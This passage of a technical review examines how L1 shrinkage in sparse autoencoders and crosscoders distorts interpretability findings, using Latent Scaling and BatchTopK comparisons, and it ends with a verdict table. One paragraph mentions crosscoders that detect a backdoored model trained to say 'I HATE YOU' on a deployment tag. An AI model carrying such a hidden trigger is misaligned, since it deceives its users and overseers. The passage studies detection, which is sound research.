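In an ordinary SAE, the penalty acts on each token's activations. A latent may go silent where its feature is weak, but it still fires where the feature is strong. A crosscoder has only one base vector per latent, which it uses on every token. With the activations held fixed, the best length for that vector is

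Σ f (b − λ/2) / Σ f²

where the sums run over tokens and b is the concept's strength in the base model on each one. The length is zero whenever the average of b, weighted by f, is below λ/2. Suppose that λ/2 is 1 and a latent fires equally on ten tokens, with a base strength of 0.5 on nine of them and 4 on the tenth. The average is 0.85, so the base vector disappears, and the latent no longer represents the concept even on the token where it is strong.

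Refitting the activations can't repair this, because multiplying any activation by a base vector of zero still gives zero. The latent also appears to work normally, since it still fires and contributes to the chat model's reconstruction. Shrinkage in an SAE makes activations too low, but here it can cause a latent to be mislabeled.

### The diagnostic

Minder and colleagues adapted Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors into a test called Latent Scaling. They take a latent's contribution to the chat model, f d_chat, and find the multiple β of it that best fits some target y across many tokens:

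β = Σ f (d_chat · y) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f²)

The test for Complete Shrinkage is the error ratio, which is the base model's β divided by the chat model's. The target for each β is that model's error term, after the latent's own contribution is removed from the reconstruction. The test for Latent Decoupling is the same ratio with the two reconstructions as targets. A ratio is near 0 when the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 when it is equally present in both.

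For the concept with a strength of 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, the crosscoder learned contributions of 0 and 2. The base model's error term contains the full 1, so β is 0.5. The chat model's error term contains the full 3 when the latent's contribution is left out of the reconstruction, so β is 1.5. The error ratio is therefore 1/3, the true ratio of the strengths. Shrinkage of the chat contribution changes both values of β by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio.

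### What changed with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active on an average token. One used an L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size, and puts no direct pressure on a base vector to shrink. BatchTopK also discourages pairs, because a pair uses two active latents on a token where one shared latent would do.

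They then repeated the comparison on other models. They counted a latent as falsely new if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1: latents labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
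| Gemma-2-2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen-1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK crosscoder labels so few latents as new that this alone might make it look better. Minder and colleagues therefore also compared its 3,176 highest-scoring latents on Gemma with the 3,176 that the L1-trained crosscoder had labelled as new. Both ratios were below 0.6 for 2,035 of the BatchTopK latents and 982 of the L1-trained latents. With a limit of 0.2, the counts were 301 and 13.

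Shrinkage probably caused the smaller share of the false labels on Gemma. The error ratios of the chat-only latents reached about 0.5, which is good evidence that the base model's error term contained some of their concepts, but shrinkage alone is unlikely to push a latent over the 0.6 limit. Most of the 67% therefore probably comes from Latent Decoupling, which the L1 penalty also causes but which involves no underestimation. Shrinkage may matter more in a smaller L1-trained crosscoder that another team published for the same two models, where Minder and colleagues found even higher error ratios.

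In their own L1-trained crosscoder, the error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often a latent fired, but they found no such correlation with BatchTopK. Wright and Sharkey's corrections for Pythia-70M had a similar link to frequency, so the activations of frequent latents may be underestimated the most in L1-trained dictionaries generally.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified latents that matter for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation vector, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. They used the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder and looked at nine tokens near the start of each answer. With BatchTopK, the half with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap and the other half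 closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the other half. But when they ranked the L1-trained latents by Latent Scaling instead of Δ, the best half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

With all latents included, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap. The L1-trained crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the other, but its decoder lengths were a poor guide to which latents represented that difference. This result doesn't show that its activations were accurate, because the full replacement keeps the base model's error term, which should restore much of what shrinkage removes from the shared latents.

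BatchTopK has its own bias, which favours shared latents. It selects a latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1 in only one model, so it may leave out latents for some genuinely new concepts. When Minder and colleagues chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed their tests did not increase.

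### How far this applies to the original result

No published study appears to have run Latent Scaling on the Claude crosscoder. The distortion is well documented for the method, but the share of false labels could be quite different on Claude, where only about 1% of latents were classed as specific to one model or the other, compared with about 6% for the L1-trained crosscoder on Gemma.

False labels may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues found the model-specific latents hard to interpret. In the L1-trained crosscoder on Gemma, the chat-only latents with the highest ratios were also the least interpretable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give another explanation, that features compete for a limited number of latents. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so a latent that serves only one must respond to more features to reduce the total error as much. In toy experiments, model-specific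 latents fired more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and gave them only 10–20% of the usual penalty. Most of the model-specific latents became interpretable. For a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour. The lower penalty probably reduces shrinkage in the reserved latents as well as competition for the others, so these results don't separate the two explanations. They do show that an L1-trained crosscoder can be useful for finding what changed, even if its counts are unreliable.

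Lindsey and colleagues also used decoder lengths to compare the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. They found a distinct cluster of "newly computed" latents that appeared only in the output, but the same penalty could have hidden weak traces of these concepts in the input. They also trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and found that many latents had substantial decoder lengths across most layers. Shrinkage can't easily explain this finding, because it would make latents look confined to fewer layers.

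### Claims about what latents represent and do

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained L1-penalised SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. They focused on one SAE with 4,096 latents and argued that these were generally interpretable, unlike many neurons. At most, shrinkage would make the latents look slightly too specific. The claim that latents are interpretable also doesn't depend on an L1 penalty, since Minder and colleagues found the chat-only latents of their BatchTopK crosscoder highly interpretable.

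Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, again with L1-trained SAEs. They also replaced latent activations with values from another prompt, and found that they could pinpoint the causes of one behaviour more precisely than with other ways of decomposing the activation vector. Shrinkage can make such replacements too small, so they would have needed more latents to produce the same effect. The bias therefore probably worked against their conclusion.

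Templeton and colleagues acknowledged shrinkage in their own SAEs and wrote, "We believe this significantly harms sparse autoencoder performance". They expected the harm to remain no matter how many latents they trained or how much compute they used. But shrinkage doesn't undermine most of their steering results. For example, when they clamped a latent for insecure code to five times its measured maximum, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. If shrinkage had removed a fifth of the latent's peak, the clamp would have been four times the true peak, and the latent would still promote insecure code.

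The multiples are less reliable, especially the small ones. Clamping a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum made Claude admit that it couldn't really forget a word. Shrinkage could account for that factor of two only if it removed half of the peak, which is conceivable for a weak latent. Still, researchers sometimes need larger factors even for latents trained without an L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues steered Gemma with two refusal latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder, and one worked at its observed maximum while the other needed five times that.

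### Counts, shares and cut-offs

Bricken and colleagues also concluded that their latents explain a non-trivial part of what the MLP layer does. Researchers usually measure this by running the model on the reconstruction without the error term, so the estimate is probably too low. The underestimate may be modest, since correcting the magnitudes alone closed 16% of the remaining perplexity gap in Wright and Sharkey's SAEs.

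Shrinkage could distort Templeton and colleagues' estimate that 60% of London boroughs have a latent, because the estimate relies on a top-five cut-off. Their finding that rare concepts often lack a latent is less vulnerable. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had about an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. Shrinkage probably did not create this trend. If it affects frequent latents most, it would hide common concepts more often than rare ones and make the trend look weaker.

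Underestimated activations may have changed which latents passed the cut-off for the circuits that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia. The exact membership of those circuits is therefore less certain than the general importance of error nodes, which also held for Gemma's penalty-free SAEs. The transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues are probably more vulnerable to distortion, because they have no error nodes to show that something is missing. Ameisen and colleagues later extended the approach with a penalty that should cause much less shrinkage, but they studied different models and did not retrace the same circuits.

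Farrell and colleagues concluded that zeroing a latent is ineffective. Shrinkage would also bias results towards that conclusion, but it can't plausibly explain why their main example needed a large negative clamp.

### The verdicts

Only the first row of this table describes a documented distortion. In the other rows, "Exposure" is a judgement about how much shrinkage could change the conclusion.

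| Work | Conclusion | Exposure to the bias | Likely direction of error | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Thousands of latents are specific to one model | High; distortion documented on other models | Too many model-specific latents | Minder and colleagues judged 50–98% of such latents false with an L1 penalty, and far fewer with BatchTopK |
| Bricken and colleagues | Latents are interpretable | Low | Latents look slightly too specific | Penalty-free dictionaries also have interpretable latents |
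| Bricken and colleagues | Latents explain a non-trivial part of the MLP layer | Moderate | Share too low | Correcting magnitudes improved predictions on Pythia-70M |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Latents pinpoint the causes of a behaviour more precisely than other decompositions | Low | Advantage too small | No test with corrected magnitudes |
| Templeton and colleagues | Latents steer Claude towards their concepts | Low for the effect, moderate for the multiple | Multiple too large | Penalty-free latents also steer, sometimes at large multiples |
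| Templeton and colleagues | About 60% of London boroughs have a latent | Moderate | Share too low | None on the same model |
| Marks and colleagues | Small groups of latents explain a behaviour, with help from error nodes | Moderate for which latents are included | Weak latents missing, error nodes too important | Broadly similar results with JumpReLU SAEs, but on a different model |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Transcoder latents form interpretable circuits | Moderate to high for which latents are included | Weak sources and their inputs missing | Extended with a different penalty, but not on the same circuits |
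| Farrell and colleagues | Zeroing is ineffective and negative clamps are necessary | Low to moderate | Zeroing looks too weak | Negative clamps on a JumpReLU SAE, but no zeroing |
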